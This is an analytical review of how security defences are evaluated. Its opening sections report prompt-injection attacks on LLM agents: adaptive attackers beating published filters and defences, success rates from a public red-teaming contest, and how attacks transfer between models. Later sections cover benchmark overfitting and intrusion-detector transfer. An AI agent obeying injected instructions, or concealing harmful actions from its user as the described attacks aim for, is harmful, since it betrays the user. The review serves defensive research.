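CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25, across five attacker goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure means that the agent resisted some attacks nearly every time while others worked almost at once, a difference hidden by the average over the five goals.

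Newer models resist single attempts better, but repeated attempts can still succeed. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### Twelve published defences

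Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero. Some protect agents against prompt injection. Others are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. The team used automated optimisation as well as a contest with more than 500 human participants, and exceeded 90% success against most of the defences. These are the results for eight of the defences against injection:

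| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
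| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Debenedetti and colleagues had doubted that repeating the user's request would stop an attacker who knew about the defense, and this experiment showed they were right.

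Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a scoring fault. This makes the result more convincing, because many agent benchmarks have had such faults.

These percentages need careful reading, because Nasr and colleagues gave themselves a great deal of computing power and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. Against the filters, their automated attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker may not be able to see. They also followed each defence's original test procedure, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. On a selection of cases, automated search succeeded in 69% and human participants in 100%, but the human figure counts a case as broken if any participant succeeded.

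As is normal in computer security, Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort that takes. They argue that a defence is not secure if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it, which seems right for an agent with access to a company's bank account. But the 96% success rate is not an estimate of how often injections succeed in everyday use, where many attackers will put in far less work. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

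### Attackers with a small budget

How much effort it takes to beat these defences is a separate question, and Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, offer a partial answer. Their automated attacker revises each injection over just six rounds. It sees only whether an attempt succeeded, and doesn't know which defence it faces. They tested ten defences on tasks from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a newer suite with more open-ended tasks. These AgentDojo results are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini:

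| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits the agent's actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The attack success rate against PIGuard is therefore 0% for a static attack, 28% for a low-effort adaptive attack and 71% for the more intensive adaptive attack that Nasr and colleagues used. The two studies had different set-ups, so these rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that even modest effort reveals a good part of the weakness.

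The underlying model affects the results as much as the attacker's budget does. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model, PIGuard let through only 4.6% of the low-budget adaptive attacks. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in just 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any defence tested against it on that model would have looked nearly perfect.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed more often when the user's request is vague. With no defence, the static attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to take its actions from a document, such as a to-do list, and 63.9% of the time or less when the user named the action. Adaptive attacks against the PIGuard filter succeeded 54.2% of the time on vague requests and 17.3% on fully specified ones. A benchmark with mostly precise requests would therefore make PIGuard look considerably better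 than one with mostly vague requests.

This attacker does not find the worst case either. It did worse than the static attack against some weak defences, because Ma and colleagues required each new injection to differ from those the attacker started with.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on two small open models, using the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate across all the defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 points higher for adaptive attacks.

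Part of that rise may come from easier targets rather than adaptation. He and colleagues measured static attacks on 420 cases, but to save computing time they ran the adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. They don't give static results for the same 40 cases alongside these averages, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from stronger attacks and how much from easier targets.

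In another experiment, similar to the work of Kus and colleagues, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to resist a mixture of known injections and new ones from an automated attacker, then tested it on static attacks missing from training. The average attack success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training also helped against attacks it hadn't included. But the success rate for one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and an adaptive attacker still succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% before training. He and colleagues found that the automated attacker had converged on two templates, so its many examples added little variety. As with the gas pipeline data, the variety of attacks in training mattered more than their number.

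They then built a defence that trains the model on a more varied set and teaches it to check each action against the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against it, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. This is a better test than a static benchmark, but the people who designed the defence also ran the attacks. There is reason to wait for outside tests, because a 2020 study cited by Ma and colleagues broke thirteen defences for image classifiers that had all already been through adaptive tests.

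### Limiting what the agent can do

All 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke depend on a model recognising or resisting bad text. A different approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to restrict its actions with ordinary software. The software might permit only the tools that the user's request calls for, or prevent text in an untrusted email from determining where a payment goes. An injection's persuasive wording can't override these rules, so the attacker has to find a permitted action that does the damage or cause a rule to be written badly.

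Ma and colleagues tested four defences of this kind, Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE, which resisted attacks much better than the filters did. For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attack success stayed at or below 11% even on the vague requests that defeated the filters. DRIFT weakened the most relative to its static score, with attack success more than doubling under adaptive attack on all three main models. It relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so part of it works like a filter.

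The defences also reduced utility. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also caused the largest drop in legitimate tasks completed. With no attacks present, DRIFT cut the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE reduced utility by at most seven points, although ROPE and this comparison have the same lead author.

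Six rounds of revision by an attacker who doesn't know the defence is a fairly gentle test. Narisetty and colleagues tried an attack designed for Progent. It targeted the writing and updating of rules, the only part of Progent that depends on a language model. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The specially designed attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases against Progent.

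The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably weak, and Narisetty and colleagues say that their low figure may reflect this as much as a strong defence. They used one handmade template, a small seven-billion-parameter model, and only eight user tasks in each of three settings. In one setting, no attack worked even on the undefended agent. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on this approach. Their figures do agree with those of Progent's developers, who reported 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks on GPT-4o. Utility under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

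*Only What You've Signed up For* (October 2026) introduces agents that can take only the actions a policy allows, and tests them against an attacker who knows about the defence. When each task came with an ideal policy, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four settings. When a language model chose the policy, attacks succeeded in about 10% of the Banking cases and none of the others, which suggests that the weak point is the choice of policy. Real users won't have an ideal policy for each request, so the 10% rate is probably closer to what they would see, at least for banking.

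These defences can't prevent some attacks. A rule that only limits which tools the agent can use won't stop an attack that needs only the tools the user's task already requires. Restricting actions also doesn't stop an injection from making the agent write a misleading summary, which the user may then act on.

The evidence for limiting an agent's actions is promising, and it is clear why this should work. But none of these tests came close to using the computing power or the hundreds of human attackers that Nasr and colleagues used against the other defences.

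### A public competition against 13 models

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public contest to attack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and staff from several of the companies whose models were tested took part in the research. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer's screen. An attack usually counted as a success only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept the user from noticing it in the agent's final reply.

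Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced a similar number of people, so the ranking probably reflects real differences between the models. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with little sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

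Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants still found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They found at least one against Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading these rates as real-world frequencies. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess much of this. The paper therefore calls the results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn.

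In other respects, the competition's rates are too low to be an upper bound. They exclude attacks that did the harm but failed to hide it. Counting those attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate. The rates also average over beginners and experts. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks with a strong automated attacker, the attack success rate for a single attempt was 4.7%, about nine times the competition figure for the same model. The tasks and the rules for success differed, so neither figure is wrong, but quoting either as the model's vulnerability requires saying who was attacking and how.

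### How attacks transfer between models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two more. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks almost never transferred in the opposite direction. Of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

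If researchers collect attacks against today's weaker models and publish them as a shared benchmark, those attacks may almost never succeed against a stronger model, because nobody designed them for it. The low success rate would be accurate for those attacks, but it would be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do to that model.

The choice of attacks also changed which model ranked worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but on the fixed set of 2,679 attacks it failed 45% of the time, less often than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova Premier (51%). Claude Opus 4.5 came first in both tests, with a failure rate of 2.5% on the fixed set.

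Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. One skilled person can therefore change the results for many models at once, so it is risky to assume that the next contest will give similar success rates.

### Keeping the attacks new

If static attacks go out of date, one solution is to keep replacing them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on Gray Swan's platform, where the organisers continually add participants' new attacks to open benchmarks and live leaderboards. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their own contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. CAISI supports the idea in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, partly because leading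 models increasingly resist well-known attacks.

Keeping attacks private can also keep a test useful for longer. Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software but published only 95 of their attacks, all of which had succeeded against Qwen and failed on every closed model. They offer to run the full set for others on request, so outside developers can't easily tune a defence to it. The participating companies, however, received the attacks on their own models so they could improve those models. A later model from one of these companies may have been trained on part of the test, which is another reason to collect new attacks.

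New attacks make it harder to measure progress, though. If the attack success rate falls from one contest to the next, the model may have improved, the scenarios may have been harder to attack, or the best participants may not have taken part. Running the same attacks on the old and new models removes that uncertainty but introduces a bias. On the fixed set, attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The set included attacks chosen because they had succeeded against the older model, but none written for the newer one.

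## How much overfitting to expect from a reused test set

Writing new attacks for every contest is expensive, and experience in other fields suggests it may be unnecessary. Researchers have found surprisingly little overfitting in image recognition, where thousands of papers have used the same test pictures, and in data-science contests, which draw tens of thousands of entries scored against the same hidden answers. Overfitting means that systems fit the quirks of particular test cases and score better on those than on new ones, and in theory such heavy reuse should cause it. Their findings are the best evidence that heavy use of a shared test does limited harm, but they may not apply to safety testbeds.

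### Systems fixed in advance

A test measures a system on a limited number of cases, so the system's score is partly luck. If researchers test many systems, the one with the best score has probably been lucky. Suppose twenty detectors would each catch 70% of attacks in the long run and make their mistakes independently. The best of the twenty would typically score about 84% on a test of 36 attacks and about 71% on a test of 10,000.

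A standard result limits how large such errors can be. As Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, state it, if researchers fix k systems before seeing any scores and test them on n independent cases, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, no score is off by more than

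√(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With δ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Independent cases | One system | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 629 (as many as AgentDojo's original cases) | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 36 (as many as SWaT's attacks) | 22.6 points | 38.4 points |

The worst-case limit on the error depends much more on the number of test cases than on the number of systems tested, because the number of systems is inside a logarithm. Testing 1,000 systems instead of one makes the limit only 1.7 times as large. With 36 attacks, the limit is too loose to be of much use even for a single system. Typical errors are smaller than these limits.

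The ARC Prize, a contest based on abstract visual puzzles, has a private test set of 100 tasks. Its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on that set by 2024, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). Even if the entrants had fixed all their systems in advance, the limit on overfitting would be 25 points.

### Choosing systems after seeing scores

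In practice, researchers look at a score, keep the changes that seem to help, and try again. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that ordinary significance tests fail under this process because they ignore the other analyses a researcher could have run. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied the problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which gave the field its name.

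The guarantee weakens because it now has to cover every system the researcher might have tested. A score on n cases can take n + 1 values, and each value could lead to a different next system, so after k − 1 scores there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible next systems (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*). Replacing k with that number in the formula makes the limit grow roughly with √(k/n). For 1,000 systems and 10,000 cases, the limit rises from 2.3 points to about 68.

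Blum and Hardt show that someone could exploit repeated scoring on the same test set. A contestant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up each set's slight advantage over chance. With 1,000 random submissions on 4,000 cases, the combined answers would score about 61%. On any other cases they would score 50%, because the contestant has learned nothing about the task.

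Their remedy, the Ladder, limits what a contestant can learn from the scores. If a team's new entry beats its previous best by at least a set margin, the team sees the new score, rounded. Otherwise it sees its old best score again, so it learns nothing from small lucky gains. With a margin of five points, a team can improve at most about 20 times, which leaves far fewer possible sequences of scores to account for. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. This guarantee applies only to the best score so far, not to every entry.

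*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a related method in which researchers can use the training data freely but can consult the test data only through an algorithm that restricts the answers.

The Ladder's formal guarantee is weak for small tests. With 629 cases and 1,000 submissions, the formula guarantees only that the error stays within about 42 points. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, with 4,000 cases, the method did much better than its guarantee. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The method would therefore give the least protection to small attack sets, which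 need it most. Anyone can also bypass it by downloading AgentDojo's cases or SWaT's labels and scoring a system privately as often as they like.

### New test images for old models

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for overfitting by rebuilding the test sets of CIFAR-10, which has very small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They collected new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling processes as closely as they could. The new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000 images, labelled by two graduate students, and the new ImageNet test set had 10,000, labelled by paid online workers. The team then ran models from about a decade of research on the new test sets.

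Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. By another measure of accuracy, the best model's drop on ImageNet equaled about five years of progress.

But the rankings hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third and the fourth became first, but most models further down stayed within about one place of their old rank.

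Recht and colleagues found that recent models lost less accuracy than older ones on new test sets. Overfitting should have the opposite effect, because the designers of recent models had the most earlier scores to learn from. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A model that scored 60% on the old test would get 46.4% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would get 68.6%, so the better model's lead would grow from 20 points to 22.2. On CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 1.69.

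This is good evidence against serious overfitting, but it doesn't rule out every kind. Recht and colleagues accept that reuse might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which would leave the rankings and the gaps between models unchanged. A harder test also tends to spread accurate models further apart, so a multiplier just above one could hide a little overfitting.

They suspected that the way they had picked the images caused most of the drop. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of images. The versions differed in how many workers had agreed that each image showed its class.

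| How they picked images | Average agreement | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's agreement | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Agreement of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions of the test had correct labels, and average agreement on the original test was 71%. A seemingly minor choice shifted accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks tested.

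Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained most of the drop in the matched version. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's agreement from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter and the new candidates hadn't, so a new image with high measured agreement was more likely to have got it by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed every image to 40 workers, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the difference, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

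Overfitting may account for some of those 3.6 points, and so may small differences between the two tests. That is not much overfitting after years of intense competition on the same images.

### One hundred and twenty contests

Contests on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, allow a cleaner test of overfitting. Kaggle usually splits each contest's test cases at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part determine the winners at the end. Because both parts come from the same collection, a difference between the two scores can't be due to new images being harder.

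Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was under two points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Even among the top 10% of submissions to the four busiest contests (which drew up to 35,247 submissions), where overfitting should be worst, the gaps were about one point at most. Stricter statistical tests found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some mild overfitting probably occurred.

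Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the cases at random. The other four had small tests. One had 90 public cases, and two had 209 and 100 private cases. The last had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum. AgentDojo and SWaT are far below this, so the five contests with larger gaps may be a better guide to them than the other 29.

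*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, reports that contestants can easily overfit the public ranking and shows contests in which public and private scores diverge. Many of these contests were selected because they had the largest average gaps, so they show that overfitting can happen but not how often.

A small private test set is also a poor check for overfitting. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a contest in ranking text search results, with 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. The leader on the public queries came fourth on average by one measure and third by another on the private queries. The drop might be due to overfitting or bad luck, and 45 queries are too few to tell which.

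### Why reuse did so little harm

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by how little overfitting these studies found. One explanation is that researchers build similar models, and a new model that makes mostly the same mistakes as an old one has little chance of getting a lucky score. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent.

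Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation, that researchers may in effect apply the Ladder themselves by responding only to clear improvements over the previous best. Recht and colleagues had little evidence to prefer either explanation, and Mania and colleagues think that several factors probably contribute.

Both explanations depend on how people behave. Neither applies when someone trains directly on the test cases or searches for lucky results, as Lyu did by keeping the best of many random attempts.

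### How many cases an attack set really has

The theory and the Kaggle study both concern future cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives three conditions that are together sufficient for a score to carry over to new cases: the system must be independent of the test data, the cases must be independent draws from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them. ImageNet and Kaggle show that researchers can often violate the first condition without making scores much less reliable. But the cases in attack sets tend to be too few, and they tend not to be independent draws from one fixed population.

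The four days of attacks on SWaT, for example, contain hundreds of thousands of one-second samples, but the samples within an attack are closely related, and a detector that notices an attack may flag thousands of them. For judging how many attacks a detector catches, the number of cases is much closer to 36, the number of attacks. Treating all the samples as independent would make the limit for 1,000 detectors too low, at well under one point. The contest with 4,000 recordings from seven people had the same problem.

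AgentDojo's 629 cases are related in a different way. Suppose an agent resists the attack in every case. If attacks succeed at a rate p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit depends on n, and so on what we count as an independent case.

| What counts as independent | Number | Upper limit on attack success |
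|---|---|---|
| Every case | 629 | 0.5% |
| Only the user tasks | 97 | 3.0% |
| Only the attacker goals | 27 | 10.5% |
| Only the attack template | 1 | 95% |

The true figure for the standard template is probably between those in the first and third rows, because cases with the same attacker goal are similar but not identical. Survey statisticians adjust for this similarity by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. AgentDojo has about 23 cases per attacker goal. If the correlation were 0.1, the 629 cases would count as about 195 independent ones and the upper limit would be 1.5%. If it were 0.5, they would count as about 52 and the limit would be 5.6%. Testers normally estimate the correlation from the results, but they can't do that when the agent never fails.

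The same issue affects results for agents that do fail. Debenedetti and colleagues report an attack success rate of 47.7% for GPT-4o, with a margin of plus or minus 3.9 points calculated as if all 629 cases were independent. If only the 27 goals were independent, the margin would be about 19 points.

The last row matters most for safety claims. With an upper limit of 95%, a perfect score against one template gives almost no statistical assurance about other templates. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four templates on GPT-4o and got very different results. Three of them, including one that just put "TODO" before the attacker's goal, succeeded in 3.7% to 5.7% of cases. The standard template succeeded in about half (47.7% in one of their tables and 57.7% in another).

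A tester who had only the "TODO" template would have reported an attack success rate of 3.7%, with a margin of error of 0.7 points by Debenedetti and colleagues' calculation. That may be a fair estimate for more attacks of the same kind, but it is more than 40 points below the rate for the standard template. Adding user tasks would narrow the margin of error but would not close that gap.

Adding templates would help, but even a thousand would not be a random sample of future attacks, because attackers adapt to the defence they face. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer had a perfect score on AgentDojo's standard attacks, but not on the new ones they wrote for it.

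### Claims that survive reuse

The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle mainly supports trusting rankings on similar data. If one defence clearly beats another on AgentDojo's standard attacks, it would probably also win on new attacks written in the same way, even if many teams have already used the benchmark. Comparisons are also more reliable than single scores because both systems face the same cases, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

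Small differences in rank mean little, even on large tests. Blum and Hardt took the ten best public entries in a Kaggle contest on photo quality and compared the leader with each of the other nine on 8,400 private cases. After correcting for the nine comparisons, they found that only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the leader. An attack set with a few dozen goals can distinguish even fewer systems.

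Claims that an agent is safe against new attacks do not have this protection. Rankings of agents under those attacks do not have it either, since the weakest model in Gray Swan's contest was not the weakest on the fixed set.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that differences between test data and later data may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse, and they question whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable. This suggests that a group with a limited budget for safety testbeds would usually learn more from adding new kinds of attack than from restricting access to the old ones.

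## Experiments that move a system to a second testbed

If differences between test data and later data matter more than reuse, researchers can measure the problem directly by taking a system developed on one testbed and scoring it on another. These experiments measure transfer, which is how far a result on one testbed holds on another. Researchers have run them in several fields, but only a few studies of industrial detectors have measured transfer, because most use a single dataset.

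### What stays the same and what changes

The meaning of a transfer result depends on how much the researchers changed the system between the two tests.

| Design | What they keep | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The trained system and all its settings | This system works in another setting |
| Retuning only | The trained system, with a new alarm threshold or a few new settings | This system works elsewhere once someone has adjusted it |
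| Retraining | Only the method | The method works wherever suitable training data exist |

Papers sometimes fail to distinguish these designs. *From Detection to Response* (2026) reports that a network intrusion detector reached 99.84% accuracy on one dataset and 95.30% on another, and calls this strong generalization. The detector's designers say they adjusted only how it compensates for rare classes, but that adjustment is part of training, so they evidently trained it again on the second dataset. The result shows that one training method works on both datasets, but not how a detector trained on the first network would perform on the second.

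*Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports testing a small neural network on WADI after training it on SWaT, without retraining it or choosing new sensors. The test is demanding because WADI has 123 sensors and actuators, more than twice as many as SWaT. But attacks make up about 60% of the WADI samples used, compared with 5.8% of WADI's test recording according to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026). With so many attacks, even a mediocre detector would have high precision.

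### Industrial detectors in a common format

Moving an industrial detector to another dataset is laborious because each dataset has its own protocol and layout. Konrad Wolsing and his colleagues built a translator, described in *IPAL* (2021), that turns every message into a record with ten fields, such as the time, the sender, the type of message and any measured values. A detector written for this format can run on data from nine industrial protocols. The team rebuilt eight published detectors this way and reproduced the original results of seven. They could not get the eighth detector's data, but its original and rebuilt versions behaved identically on substitute data.

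They then took three detectors that monitor the physical process, all originally tested on SWaT, and ran them on one part of each of three plants, retraining them for each plant. The table shows how many attacks each detector caught.

| Detector | SWaT, first stage | WADI, first stage | HAI, boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 9 | 4 | Flagged most of the recording |
| Seq2Seq-NN | 10 | 8 | 2, with 5 false alarms |
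| PASAD | 6 | 2 | 2, with 22 false alarms |

The datasets contain different numbers of attacks, so these counts are not detection rates. Even so, the methods clearly remained somewhat useful on WADI, a similar water plant, but were of very little use on HAI's boiler, where the readings are noisier and repeat less regularly. The IPAL team conclude that Seq2Seq-NN generalises, which is reasonable for WADI but overstated for HAI. PASAD's result on WADI may understate its ability, because limited computing power constrained its training.

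The team also tested two network detectors, one that learns the usual time between packets and one that learns their usual order. Their designers had tested them on artificial attacks inserted into recordings, so the team used three datasets that already contained attacks. The order detector caught every packet of a flooding attack on a power grid and 95% of the packets in a subtler attack on the same grid. It caught none in a third attack, which altered readings in transit without changing the order of messages. The timing detector caught 98% of the third attack but none of the subtler grid attack. Either detector could look clearly better in a paper that used only one of these datasets.

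Two of the network detectors raised alarms continually on a fourth dataset, from a water-distribution testbed. The team traced these alarms to a message sequence missing from the training data and to a missing margin of error. They judged both faults easy to fix and left the alarms out of their count. An operator would probably have made the same repairs, but the team chose them after looking at the test recording, so this was also tuning to the test.

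More recent comparisons cover many more detectors but are harder to interpret. The review *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) tabulates scores on SWaT and WADI. Scores tend to be lower on WADI, though the two best methods have an F1 above 0.97 on both. This may not show that the methods transfer, because random scores do almost as well on both testbeds with point adjustment. If the best methods' scores also depend on point adjustment, they are high on both testbeds because researchers applied the same faulty scoring rule to both.

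### Swapping network datasets

Network intrusion researchers can more easily test a system on a second testbed without changing it, because different networks produce similar kinds of records. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, trained a random forest on each of two datasets. The models classified 95.08% of records correctly on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on TON_IoT. When the researchers tested each model on the other dataset, accuracy fell to 39.54% on UNSW-NB15 and 38.07% on TON_IoT.

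Logistic regression, a simpler method, had 77.79% accuracy on TON_IoT after one of these moves. But its precision and recall imply that about 78% of the test records were attacks, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have been just as accurate. The random forest did worse than such a detector when moved in either direction, and its figures imply that it flagged normal records more often than attacks.

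Results worse than guessing suggest that something besides unfamiliar attacks went wrong. The two datasets share only seven features, so Hossain and colleagues used those seven in the swapped tests and the full set in the original ones. They did not report how well the random forest performs with those seven features when it is trained and tested on the same dataset, so readers can't tell how much of the lost accuracy came from changing datasets and how much from using fewer features.

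*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) compares results across two datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, which share their features and many of their attack tools. A random forest trained and tested on an ordinary random split of the 2017 data had an F1 of 0.997. When it was trained on the 2018 data instead, its F1 on the 2017 data was 0.459.

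Most of that fall happens before the detector changes networks. One attack can produce thousands of nearly identical records, and a random split puts some in training and others in the test. Campos therefore also ran a stricter test that kept each attack's records together, or grouped records by recording day where the data did not identify separate attacks. The table compares the best result from this stricter test with the result after training on the other dataset. XGBoost builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the ones before it.

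| Test data | Method | F1, trained on the same dataset (strict test) | F1, trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Random forest | 0.519 | 0.459 |
| 2017 | XGBoost | 0.596 | 0.274 |
| 2018 | Random forest | 0.767 | 0.776 |
| 2018 | XGBoost | 0.580 | 0.381 |

By this comparison, the random forest lost little or no performance when moved to the second testbed, while XGBoost lost a lot. Campos concludes that the models transfer poorly, which is true of XGBoost. The bigger problem with the random forest is that its score of 0.997 overstated how well it performed on the dataset it was trained on. Errors in the data also affect the results. On a corrected version of the 2017 dataset, the best F1 in the strict test rose from 0.596 to 0.949, although that version also kept only successful attacks, which may have been easier to detect.

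Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested detectors on attacks recorded in other networks and found that they missed most of them, with some exceptions. One detector, trained on a dataset without botnet traffic (traffic from hijacked computers under remote control), still detected it with an F1 of 82%. Another coped well with denial-of-service attacks carried out by different means from those in its training data. In these tests the normal traffic still came from each detector's home network. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) distinguishes this from moving to a completely new dataset, where unfamiliar normal traffic can also cause false alarms.

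### Deepfakes collected online

Deepfake detectors, which identify AI-generated or AI-altered video, audio and images, performed much worse when researchers tested them on material from the internet. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from social media and from users of a deepfake-detection service. When they ran open-source detectors on it, the area under the ROC curve was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Guessing scores 0.5, so a fall of that size would leave even a near-perfect detector close to guessing.

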